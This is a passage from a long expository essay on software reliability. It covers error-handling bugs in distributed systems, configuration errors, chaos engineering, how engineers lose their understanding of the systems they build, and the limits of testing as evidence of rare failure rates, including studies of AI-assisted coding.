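To find the simpler mistakes, which accounted for 58 percent of the catastrophic failures, testers could have started from the error handlers instead of trying to predict the chain of events. A tester can force the error that activates each handler, whatever might cause that error in production. HDFS had 2,652 handlers, and testing them all would take a lot of work, but far less than testing a billion sequences of events.

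### A tool that looks for three patterns

Yuan and colleagues wrote a program called Aspirator that searches code, without running it, for the first three patterns in the table. It would have caught 33 percent of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written mainly in Java. That figure overstates how well the tool would do on other failures, because the researchers derived its rules from these same ones.

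The better test was on current versions of nine systems, which had 36,745 error handlers in total. Aspirator took less than 15 seconds per system and found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable handlers whose effects the researchers could not determine. It also raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the bugs and questionable handlers to the developers, who fixed or confirmed 143 and rejected 17. Some of those 143 might never have caused an outage.

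One developer explained the neglect by writing, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Another had left a handler in HBase empty except for a comment that the error would never happen, although a large enough number could cause it. Developers also neglect error handling to meet release deadlines. When Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers.

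AI coding agents, which write and submit changes to software, also leave much of their error-handling code untested. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured which lines the tests ran in 1,877 accepted changes by such agents. Tests missed 81.0 percent of the error-handling lines in Python and 86.0 percent in Java. In Java, they missed only 13.3 percent of the lines that choose between ordinary cases. The Java figure for error handling is based on 43 lines, and the study has no comparison group of human programmers.

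### Are such failures unavoidable?

The Toronto study supports part of Perrow's argument that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to have accidents. Hardware breaks, people enter wrong settings, and many of the sequences that followed were hard to predict. But a large share of the catastrophes depended on a final mistake that a developer could have found with modest effort, by reading the handler or running it once. Perrow's argument better fits the 34 percent of catastrophes that involved complex mistakes.

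The researchers had the advantage of hindsight because they knew which handler had failed. Aspirator found new bugs without that knowledge, which partly answers this objection. The exact proportions are less certain because the sample included only 48 catastrophic failures. The sampling margin around the 58 percent runs from about 44 to 71 percent. HBase accounted for 21 of the 48 failures, and Cassandra, whose developers were unusually careful with exceptions, accounted for two.

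The sample also includes only failures that users noticed and developers could explain. Nobody reported the errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so the study cannot measure how often handlers work. The logs contained an explicit error message in 76 percent of the failures, but users may be less likely to report problems that leave no trace. *Why iCloud Fails* (2026) summarises a University of Waterloo study of 136 failures in 25 systems, all caused by network faults that cut some machines off from others. Ninety percent of those failures were silent, with no alert, log entry or error returned to the user.

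Three machines are not always enough, either. *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2026) covers ten systems, including four of the five in the Toronto study, and describes faults that become harmful as a system grows. Many involve code that repeats a step more times as the system gets bigger. Microsoft's lock contention and most metastable failures would also be hard to provoke on a small, lightly loaded test cluster.

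Commercial cloud services may have a different mix of causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the severe incidents it examined closely. Only 7.6 percent of the fixes were code changes, because engineers under time pressure preferred faster remedies such as restoring an earlier version. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain some of that gap. Microsoft does not disclose the number of incidents.

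Empirical studies of failures are scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, discusses only 11. The problems found in these studies include slow diagnosis, complex dependencies and faulty automation.

### Wrong settings that appear during recovery

The Toronto study mostly excluded wrong settings, which users tend to discuss in forums rather than bug reports. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) covers 546 of them, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source programs. Depending on the system, 70.0 to 85.5 percent were mistakes in the value of a setting. Of those mistakes, 38.1 to 53.7 percent broke a clear rule about format or allowed values, so an automatic check could have caught them. But checking one program's settings is often not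 enough, because 21.7 to 57.3 percent of all the errors involved settings outside the system, sometimes on other machines.

A wrong setting can also go unnoticed until something else fails. For example, a program may not read the setting that identifies its backup machine until the main machine breaks. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, found that such latent errors made up 47.6 percent of customers' configuration problems at a large American storage company but 75.0 percent of the severe ones. They also examined settings for recovery, backup and similar functions in six programs. In HDFS, 41 of 44 such settings had no dedicated check when the program started. If the path to a security key was wrong, for instance, HDFS would start normally and fail only when it tried to switch to its backup.

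Xu and colleagues built a tool that generates start-up checks, which imitate the code that will later use each setting. The tool detected more than 75 percent of 58 real latent errors. Because the checks run at start-up, an administrator can correct a mistyped setting before anything depends on it.

### Fault injection and chaos engineering

Engineers can test error handling by deliberately causing errors, a method called *fault injection*. They might delay a message, switch off a server or make a program's attempt to open a file fail, and then observe whether the system handles the error. Researchers have begun to use this method on AI agents, as in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026).

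*Chaos engineering* applies fault injection to whole systems, preferably while real customers are using them. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe how the video company Netflix developed it. A program called Chaos Monkey switches off randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond, so Netflix's engineers expect to lose servers and design for it. Basiri and colleagues cite the Toronto finding of 92 percent as a reason to test error conditions as well as normal use.

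Basiri and colleagues illustrate the method with Netflix's bookmark service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should simply start from the beginning. The engineers hypothesize that losing bookmarks will not change the number of videos people start each second. They split a small percentage of users into two groups and make every request to the bookmark service fail for one group only. If fewer people in that group manage to start a video, the engineers have found a weakness. If the numbers match, they have more confidence in the system, but only for this kind of failure under that day's conditions. Since Netflix changes its software constantly, Basiri and colleagues recommend repeating experiments automatically.

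Engineers call the damage an experiment does to users its *blast radius*. Limiting the damage to a few users makes experiments in production acceptable, but it can hide failures that depend on total load. In the earlier retry model, with 400 new requests a second, an experiment that delays answers for one percent of users raises the load only to 408 requests a second, while a real fault that delays answers for everyone raises it to 1,200, which is more than the server can handle.

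An experiment also tests only the faults that someone has chosen to inject. Basiri and colleagues suggest choosing them from past outages and other events that engineers think could cause trouble. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering in practice, recommends basing hypotheses on specific scenarios, past incidents and the knowledge of the system's experts. When Basiri and colleagues wrote, Netflix's experiments had concentrated on hardware and software failures, and changing settings was still only an idea. Switching off servers would not have revealed that Google's software crashed on blank fields or that Cloudflare's crashed on an oversized file.

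A test may introduce the right fault and still miss a failure if the other conditions are wrong. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an AWS outage in July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a management program put too many little-used pieces of data on a few servers. Those servers' status reports became so long that they arrived late, so the program treated the servers as unhealthy and moved their data to others, which then failed in the same way. A test could have started this loop by switching off one server, but only if it also had many little-used pieces of data and many pieces on each server.

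The tool CSnake looks for each step of a failure loop in a separate test. One test might show that losing a server causes data to pile up elsewhere, and another that a pile-up causes the loss of a server. CSnake joins the two into a possible loop after a rough check that both can happen under the same conditions. It found 15 new faults of this kind in five systems, including one in HBase for which no single existing test met all the conditions. Developers had confirmed five and fixed two. With CSnake, engineers don't have to imagine the whole chain, but the tool still injects only selected kinds of error. It generally leaves out errors that can arise at almost any line of code, such as the use of a missing value, which crashed Google's software.

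## When builders no longer understand what they have built

Engineers use what they know about their system to decide which errors to inject and which changes to make. Nobody knows all of a large system, and what each engineer does know goes out of date. Writers on computing noticed this gap between what a system does and what its makers understand as early as 1960, though they disagreed about its cause.

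### Machines too fast to criticise

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that even if a machine's designers can understand everything it does "sooner or later", it may finish its task long before they do, too soon for their criticism to prevent any harm. For example, the owner of a bottle factory might program it for maximum output and go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody wants, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

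An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send the brain no signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. In the Microsoft outage of November 2026, most of the gateway servers had failed before the engineers worked out where the load was coming from.

Wiener also discussed programs that learn. A game-playing program of the time scored each possible move by adding up factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces, each multiplied by a weight. A learning version periodically reviewed past games and chose the weights that best matched the winning games. According to Wiener, such programs could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and so were no longer completely under their control.

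Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied later that year that a machine has no intentions except those its programmer gave it or those that follow from the programmer's rules. Samuel knew the rules of his own program. But a programmer can know how a program adjusts its weights without knowing what strategy it will have after 20 hours, and Wiener's argument about time depends only on that point.

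In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a more ordinary way for builders to lose their understanding of a system. Teams build large systems over many years, and by the time an organisation depends on one, most of the original programmers have left or moved to other work. No person or small group understands how it works inside. The remaining staff can only add to the system, because they fear that any substantial change might stop it for good. This can happen even to a slow program that doesn't learn. Weizenbaum argued mainly from experience and offered little data on how common such systems were.

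### Programs that lose their programmers

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that when programmers leave, they take with them a *theory* of the program, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world, why it has its present form and how best to fit in something new. Naur thought that documents could never hold all of this, because extending a program well requires seeing which of its existing capabilities a new demand resembles, and people cannot reduce that kind of recognition to rules any more than they can reduce recognizing a face or a tune.

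One of the two cases Naur gives as evidence involves a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the machine. A second group of programmers extended it with the help of annotated code, full documentation and advice from the original group. Several times they proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, even though the documentation discussed these at length. The original group spotted the mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made that structure useless.

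The other case was a 200,000-line program for monitoring factories. The producer's own fault-finders had worked on it for years and needed little besides the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance but regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders cleared up easily.

Naur said a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone and advised new teams to write a new program instead, though he conceded that a new team nearly always has some contact with the old one's knowledge. Two anecdotes cannot support so absolute a claim, but they do support the milder claim that good documentation can leave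 out, or fail to get across, what a programmer needs to make a change safely.

Builders need to understand a finished program mainly because they will probably have to change it. Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system with Laszlo Belady, argued in 1980 that most useful programs cannot be left alone. A program that multiplies numbers may never need changing, but a payroll or air traffic control program serves a human activity that keeps changing, partly because people work differently once they have the program. Lehman's first law of software evolution holds that such a program must keep changing or become less and less useful. His second holds that its complexity grows as people change it, unless they do extra work to keep it down.

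These "laws" are generalisations from a small number of large systems, and they include no rates. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported in 2000 that Linux, a freely available operating system, had been growing increasingly fast, although Lehman's work had led them to expect a slowdown. Their result is evidence against Lehman's account of how complexity limits growth, but not against the need for change, since few programs have changed as much as Linux.

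### How a sensible change goes wrong

Together, these arguments explain how a change can look safe and then fail in production. Suppose the shop's payment program still sends its list of charges to the card company at midnight. In the second year, a new programmer adds subscriptions. At 11:30 every night, a separate program puts the day's renewals on the list, and at six the next morning it cancels any subscription whose payment has not gone through. The first programmer leaves, and then the second.

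Two years later, the card company sets an earlier deadline, so an engineer changes the sending time to 11 p.m. She thinks the list holds only website orders, which was true when she learned about it. She therefore expects the change only to delay late orders by a day, and a test with website orders confirms this. That night, the renewals join the list half an hour after it is sent. In the morning, the subscription program finds no payments and cancels every subscription that was due for renewal.

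A rough calculation shows how fast knowledge can go out of date. Suppose 1 percent of a system's parts change each week, chosen at random, and an engineer does not keep up. After a year, her picture of any one part is still right with a probability of

0.99⁵² ≈ 0.59

If she needs a correct picture of five parts to judge a change, the chance that she has all five right is 0.59⁵, or about 7 percent. An engineer who is only three months behind has a 52 percent chance. Real engineers keep up with the parts they work on, so they do better than this on familiar changes. That would not have helped the engineer at the shop, who did not know that the subscription program used the list.

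### Engineers surprised by their own systems

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes three real cases. SNAFUcatchers was a consortium of the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. At a meeting of about 20 people in New York in March 2017, engineers from each company presented a disturbance in their own systems and explained how they had dealt with it.

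One team wanted to build a single test server. The available version of Apache, the software that serves web pages, did not work with a new application, so someone changed the automatic installation instructions to fetch the newest version. An update program that checked for new instructions every ten minutes then began installing the new Apache on several hundred servers, where Apache failed to start. The team had believed that installing one server could not affect the others. Their monitoring tools also ran on Apache, so they failed too. The site kept running on a few servers whose automatic updates happened to be broken.

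At another company, a normally reliable system started up so slowly that even the simplest command took minutes. Nothing seemed wrong with the main server or the network. The cause was Logstash, a program running elsewhere that collected log messages. It was accepting them only occasionally, so they piled up on the main server. An audit program on that server recorded every command an engineer typed, and each command now had to wait while the program tried to write to the log. The engineers therefore slowed the server further as they investigated. They considered a cause outside the server only late in the search, and shutting down Logstash ended the problem.

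The third team's service for building and testing software kept stalling. Each time the team restarted it, it recovered for a while. Its message queue, which an outside company hosted, was returning errors, even though the control panel showed it as healthy and the provider told the team that nothing was wrong. The stalling ended when the team moved to a new queue. The team normally made such changes with the service that had failed, so it had to use a fallback method.

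All three teams were surprised, mostly by connections they had not known about, and a common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way." The workshop report attributes this to the fact that engineers cannot see running software directly. They type commands, read screens and infer the rest from a mental model, which is always incomplete and soon out of date. The report opens with Woods' theorem, its name for the unproven observation that any one person's model of a system rapidly becomes less accurate as the system grows more complex.

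All three cases involved surprises, but the companies chose which cases to present, so readers can infer little about how often engineers misunderstand their systems. The Ohio State researchers who led the discussion already shared Cook's view that complex systems fail through combinations of hidden flaws, and the cases illustrate that view more than they test it.

One participant proposed the term *dark debt* for weaknesses in the interactions between parts that nobody can recognise until they cause trouble. *Technical debt*, by contrast, consists of known shortcuts that programmers take to finish sooner and can clean up later. The claim that nobody could have recognised dark debt seems too strong for the Apache case. The spread to all servers was a default setting that an engineer could have found by looking it up, although no one had a reason to do so.

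### What modular design can and cannot hide

Thousands of people can build reliable software that none of them understands as a whole. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly claimed that developers can no longer understand, see or control all the parts of what they build, but they don't need to. Engineers divide a large program into *modules*, parts that other parts may use only through a stated interface. Someone who uses a module has to know what its interface specifies but not how the module implements it.

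In 1972, David Parnas, a Canadian computer scientist, showed that the way a program is divided into modules affects how much of it must be rewritten when something changes. He compared two designs for a small program that made an alphabetical index. In the first, each module performed one step of the processing, and all of them worked directly on the stored text. Changing how the program stored the text meant rewriting every module. In the second, one module handled the storage and the others got the text through it, so only that module had to be rewritten. The engineer in the earlier calculation would then need an up-to-date picture of one part instead of five, and her chance of having it after a year away would rise from 7 to 59 percent.

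Naur was not persuaded. He discussed a study of a large commercial system with 500 programmers that traced the extent to which changes stayed within single modules. He took remarks in the study, such as "decisions were implemented in the wrong block", as a sign that programmers must understand the whole design to know which module a change belongs in. That may be true of the people who set the module boundaries, but most of the 500 programmers presumably knew only a small part of the system, and it was still in commercial use.

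The reply is weaker for things that interfaces usually leave out. An interface typically specifies what a module will return, but seldom how long the module may take, how much memory it uses or what else depends on the same machine. The log in the second STELLA case shows how such a detail can affect other modules. Suppose a server writes 100 log messages a second, the collecting program accepts 90, and a buffer on the server can hold 5,000. The buffer fills in 500 seconds. Until then, every write succeeds at once, and nothing looks different on the server's side of the interface. After that, every program that writes to the log has to wait for space, including programs that are otherwise unrelated.

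The modules shared their installation instructions in the Apache case and a list in the shop. The list's interface let a program add a charge but did not guarantee when the list would be sent. These facts all concerned timing or shared resources, and a programmer could have used each interface correctly without learning them.

Designers can write some of these facts into the interface. They can set a time limit on each request, give each module its own share of memory or run the modules on separate machines. The program that recorded commands could have dropped a record when the log was full and let the engineer's command go ahead. But the company kept those records to show that it was following rules, and gaps in them might have been unacceptable. Designers also have to know that two modules share something before they can limit its use. Modular design greatly reduces how much any one person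 has to understand, as long as someone keeps track of what the modules share.

### Code that developers did not write

AI assistants let developers produce working code without working out the solution themselves. Such a program might be dead from the start on Naur's account, because no one ever had its theory. Researchers have begun to test whether developers understand such code less well.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied 35 students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. They did not know that a test would follow. The experimenters then planted four errors in each of a participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

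| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Using the assistant removed between a sixth and two fifths of the advantage that an author has over a stranger in knowing the code, depending on the measure. The effect on time per error is uncertain. The data are compatible with people being anywhere from 1 to 38 percent faster on code they had written by hand.

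The assistant also saved about ten minutes of programming per task, far more than the extra half minute of searching. For programs this small, that seems worthwhile unless one of the extra errors people missed reaches production. Several participants expected the loss of understanding to grow with the size of the program, but the experiment could not test this because each task used a single short piece of code. Participants made no obvious extra effort to check the AI's work, and ten admitted checking it only superficially. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less. The assistant was a fairly small model. When the researchers tried it, it never solved one of the three tasks on the first attempt, so participants often had to engage with its output. A stronger model would leave them less to do, and they might learn less.

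Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete a task with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Anthropic, which employs both researchers and sells AI coding assistants, reported against its commercial interest that the group with AI had learned significantly less. Engineer's Codex puts the difference at 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could be small or very large. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. On average, the AI group was not significantly faster, although people who handed the whole task to the AI saved some time.

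More autonomous tools may have a larger effect. Oertel and colleagues summarise an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

Other studies found no such loss. Alakmeh and colleagues, whom Oertel and colleagues also cite, found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with and without AI. But they had only 21 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and those who let the AI lead struggled when they had to work without it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) had students extend an existing program with GitHub Copilot. The students performed much better with it but showed no measurable difference in how well they understood the program. After writing,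 those who understood more went back to look at the code 4.7 times as often as the others. Checking may improve understanding, or people who understand a program may check it more.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether using AI to write code makes it harder for other developers to extend. First, 76 developers added a feature to a program, about half of them with AI. Another 75 developers then extended the resulting programs without AI. They worked about as fast on the AI-assisted code as on the rest, and the quality of their work was similar. The two developers in the first group who had added the most code with AI also received the highest scores for code quality.

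These results are compatible, because AI-assisted code can be as easy for a stranger to read as any other code even if the person who produced it knows it less well than an author normally would. Naur would have expected this, since he held that the theory of a program is in the programmer's head rather than in the text. On a team where most of the code comes from AI, the colleague who produced a module may therefore be less able to help when it fails.

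In *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026), John Allspaw, a consultant who studies how engineers handle outages, describes how builders' loss of understanding could go unnoticed. He applies a pattern that the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker found with earlier technology. A new tool raises managers' expectations and adds complexity. Staff meet the expectations by working around the complexity, which hides it from everyone else, so the system seems to run smoothly. When a situation arises that the workarounds do not cover, people blame human error. Allspaw's example of AI-written code is hypothetical, constructed to show that the pattern is plausible.

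### The patching argument of November 2026

A related argument appeared in the news in November 2026, after Microsoft's email service, the US air traffic system, several banks and the internal network of the National Security Agency all had disruptions within six days. In *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), Prince Kohli, who heads a software testing company, said AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies rush out repairs, "often without fully understanding how those changes will affect interconnected systems". His company would gain if customers believed this. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, also blamed the disruptions on patching at a much larger scale than before.

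The argument fits the mechanism described by Naur and Lehman, but nobody has measured the cause it proposes. Only the NSA outage has a specific link to a security repair. Clayton said that some systems had failed to restart after companies patched PHP, a widely used programming language in which AI had helped find flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft said that AI and agents had not caused its outage, and the transport secretary blamed the air traffic failure on a contractor who was replacing copper wiring.

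Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, cites a count of 89,849 published flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The records do not show which of these flaws AI found, and the number needing urgent repair has hardly grown.

Outages can also become more common because companies install more repairs, even if engineers are as careful and understand their work as well as before. If each repair has one chance in a thousand of breaking something, a company that installs 100 a month has about a 10 percent chance of at least one breakage that month, and a company that installs 200 has about an 18 percent chance. To test Kohli's claim, researchers would need to know how many repairs companies installed and whether the share that caused trouble had risen. Companies rarely publish either figure.

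## How much testing can show about rare failures

Before a company installs a repair or a new version, its engineers usually test it until every test passes. Those passes are evidence that failures will be rare, but the number of tests limits how rare the engineers can claim they are. The failure rate they can claim is low enough for much everyday software, but far too high for an aircraft or a service that handles billions of requests.

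### What a clean run proves

In Butler and Finelli's model, each input makes a program fail with probability p. If an engineer picks n test inputs independently and at random from real use, the chance that they all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The engineer chooses a confidence level c, usually 95 percent, and looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have a chance of only 1 − c. Solving for p gives

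p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

If a program passes 29 tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 10 percent. The same confidence takes 299 tests for a rate below 1 percent and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1 percent. Unless the number of tests, n, is very small, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Engineers therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and about 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million.

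The 95 percent means that a program that fails more often than the bound would fail at least one of the tests at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that this particular program meets the bound, which also depends on what the engineer knew about the program before testing.

At one order a second, the online shop could still make 86 wrong charges a day after passing all 2,995 tests. To lower the bound on its failure rate to one in a million, the shop would need five weeks of real orders without a failure.

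In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (2024), Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues apply the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. About 600 photographs of people under 18, all judged correctly, would support a claim of 99.5 percent reliability. The researchers treat this as a rule of thumb, because the formula assumes that every photograph is equally hard, and a 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old. In their method, testers also set the software's cut-off age after seeing the results, at a level that lets no child through, and the researchers acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. Debugging creates the same problem. If engineers keep repairing a program until it passes a fixed set of 299 tests, it has to pass 299 new ones before they can claim a failure rate below 1 percent.

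Allowing no failures in a series of tests also rejects many adequate programs. A program that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the permitted 1 percent, has only a 22 percent chance of passing all 299 tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for test series that tolerate some failures, which suits learned software because such software always makes some mistakes. By that formula, a series of about 2,000 tests would accept this program 80 percent of the time and a program at the 1 percent limit only 5 percent of the time.

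### One failure in a billion

Butler and Finelli did this arithmetic for software that controls aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. A typical target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure:

| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
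|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Establishing a 95 percent bound on the failure rate would take three times as long, and the system would have to run without failing. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. Computers have become far cheaper since, and a million simulated copies would reach the expected first failure in about 14 months. But the engineers would have to trust that the simulation matches a real aircraft in real weather.

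Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception, because the number of tests needed depends on the number of inputs. A flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years. With one input a day it is 16 months, and with one a month it is 16 days. Butler and Finelli considered these figures optimistic, since slow systems usually do more work on each input and someone has to check every answer.

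Testing might be enough for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, because it seldom has to act. Its designers state the target as a probability of failure each time it is needed. For the Sizewell B power station in England, the target was one in 10 million. Showing that would take 30 million tests without a failure, or 35 days at a tenth of a second each. A later British project, the UK EPR, required one in a billion, which would take nine and a half years at the same rate. A realistic test would probably take much longer than a tenth of a second, since it has to feed in a whole sequence of sensor readings.

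### Extrapolating from repaired faults

Programs usually improve during testing because engineers repair each fault they find. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to that improvement to predict how reliable the program will be after further repairs. If these predictions were trustworthy, engineers might not have to wait for the rarest failures to occur during testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, A1, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They fitted a line on which each repair divides the rate by about four. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure once in 107 trillion inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to find. For the other five programs in the experiment,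 the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

Even this assumes that the pattern of six repairs continues for another 17. That pattern was already weakening in A1, where none of the last three repairs even halved the failure rate. A different curve would not help much, though. The last fault engineers have to remove causes failures only slightly more often than the target allows, so finding it by testing takes nearly as long as testing for the target directly.

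### Separately written versions

Aircraft designers protect against broken hardware by installing three computers and letting them vote. *N-version programming* applies the idea to software. Separate teams write the same program, all the versions run on each input, and the majority answer wins. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together with a probability of about

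3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can measure a rate of one in a million, so if the versions failed independently, testing could show very high reliability. Without independence, the calculation is worthless, because, as Butler and Finelli point out, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 percent an hour.

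In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An experiment can refute independence, but it cannot establish it for very reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability more than 300 times.

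Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screening of 200 tests. One of those 48 later failed on 10,469 of a million inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 12 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, so it is not very surprising that one did.

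Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them when the triangle they form is long and flat. Versions from different agents and in different languages made this mistake on exactly the same inputs.

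Voting still helped. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs and groups of three on 131. No failures occurred in 56 percent of single versions, compared with 68 percent of groups. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of the single-version average. Voting removes a mistake made by one version but not one shared by two of the three, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The experiment used a single specification, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for other programs.

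### Combining kinds of evidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. They also found that engineers could make stronger claims by combining test results with growth models, the structure of the system and evidence of good engineering practice than by using any one kind of evidence. Even these claims often fell short of real requirements by several powers of ten.

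Suppose careful design makes an engineer 90 percent sure that a program has no faults. If the only possible fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 uses, then 3,000 clean tests reduce the engineer's doubt from 10 percent to about half a percent. If it would cause a failure once in a million uses, the program would almost certainly pass 3,000 tests even with the fault, so the doubt stays at about 10 percent. The initial confidence still lowers the expected failure rate tenfold, to one in 10 million uses.

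The 90 percent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and complained that nobody collected data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Engineers who used a leading safety standard also disagreed about what following it implied about a system's reliability.

By then some engineers wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults, and others cited the 1993 argument to defend certifying aircraft software without a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions. They argued that disputes over which practices give better assurance need probabilities because they are about how often the resulting systems will fail. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, the authorities can refuse to allow the system, accept the uncertainty openly or set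 a less strict requirement for its early years. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

### Tests that differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the tests follow the *operational profile*, meaning how often each kind of input and condition occurs in production. Suppose the shop's testers run 300,000 orders on a healthy network without a failure, which puts the failure rate below one in 100,000. In production, the network is faulty during 1 percent of orders, and the program charges a fifth of those customers twice. Even if the program fails on ordinary orders as often as the tests allow, the true rate is

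0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002

That is one order in 500, or 200 times the supposed bound. More than 99 percent of the failures come from the condition that the testers left out. A test of 1,500 orders drawn at random from production would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. Microsoft's load tests on machines with fewer processor cores had the same weakness. When testers leave out a condition, the software could fail every time that condition occurs. If the condition makes up 1 percent of real use, they cannot claim an overall failure rate much below 1 percent, however many other tests pass.

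Wiesbrock shows that the mix of test cases changes the measured accuracy even when the tests cover every kind of input. An image program recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the program would be right 90.7 percent of the time. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

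For a more complicated environment, such as a railway with driverless trains, Wiesbrock proposes writing the profile as a model. Engineers list the types of track, signal, weather and other conditions, and estimate how common each is and how they depend on one another. Software then calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases in those proportions. Engineers can also use the model to re-weight old results, provided they have tests for every combination that matters. They have to think of the conditions themselves, so the tests will omit any condition that nobody lists.

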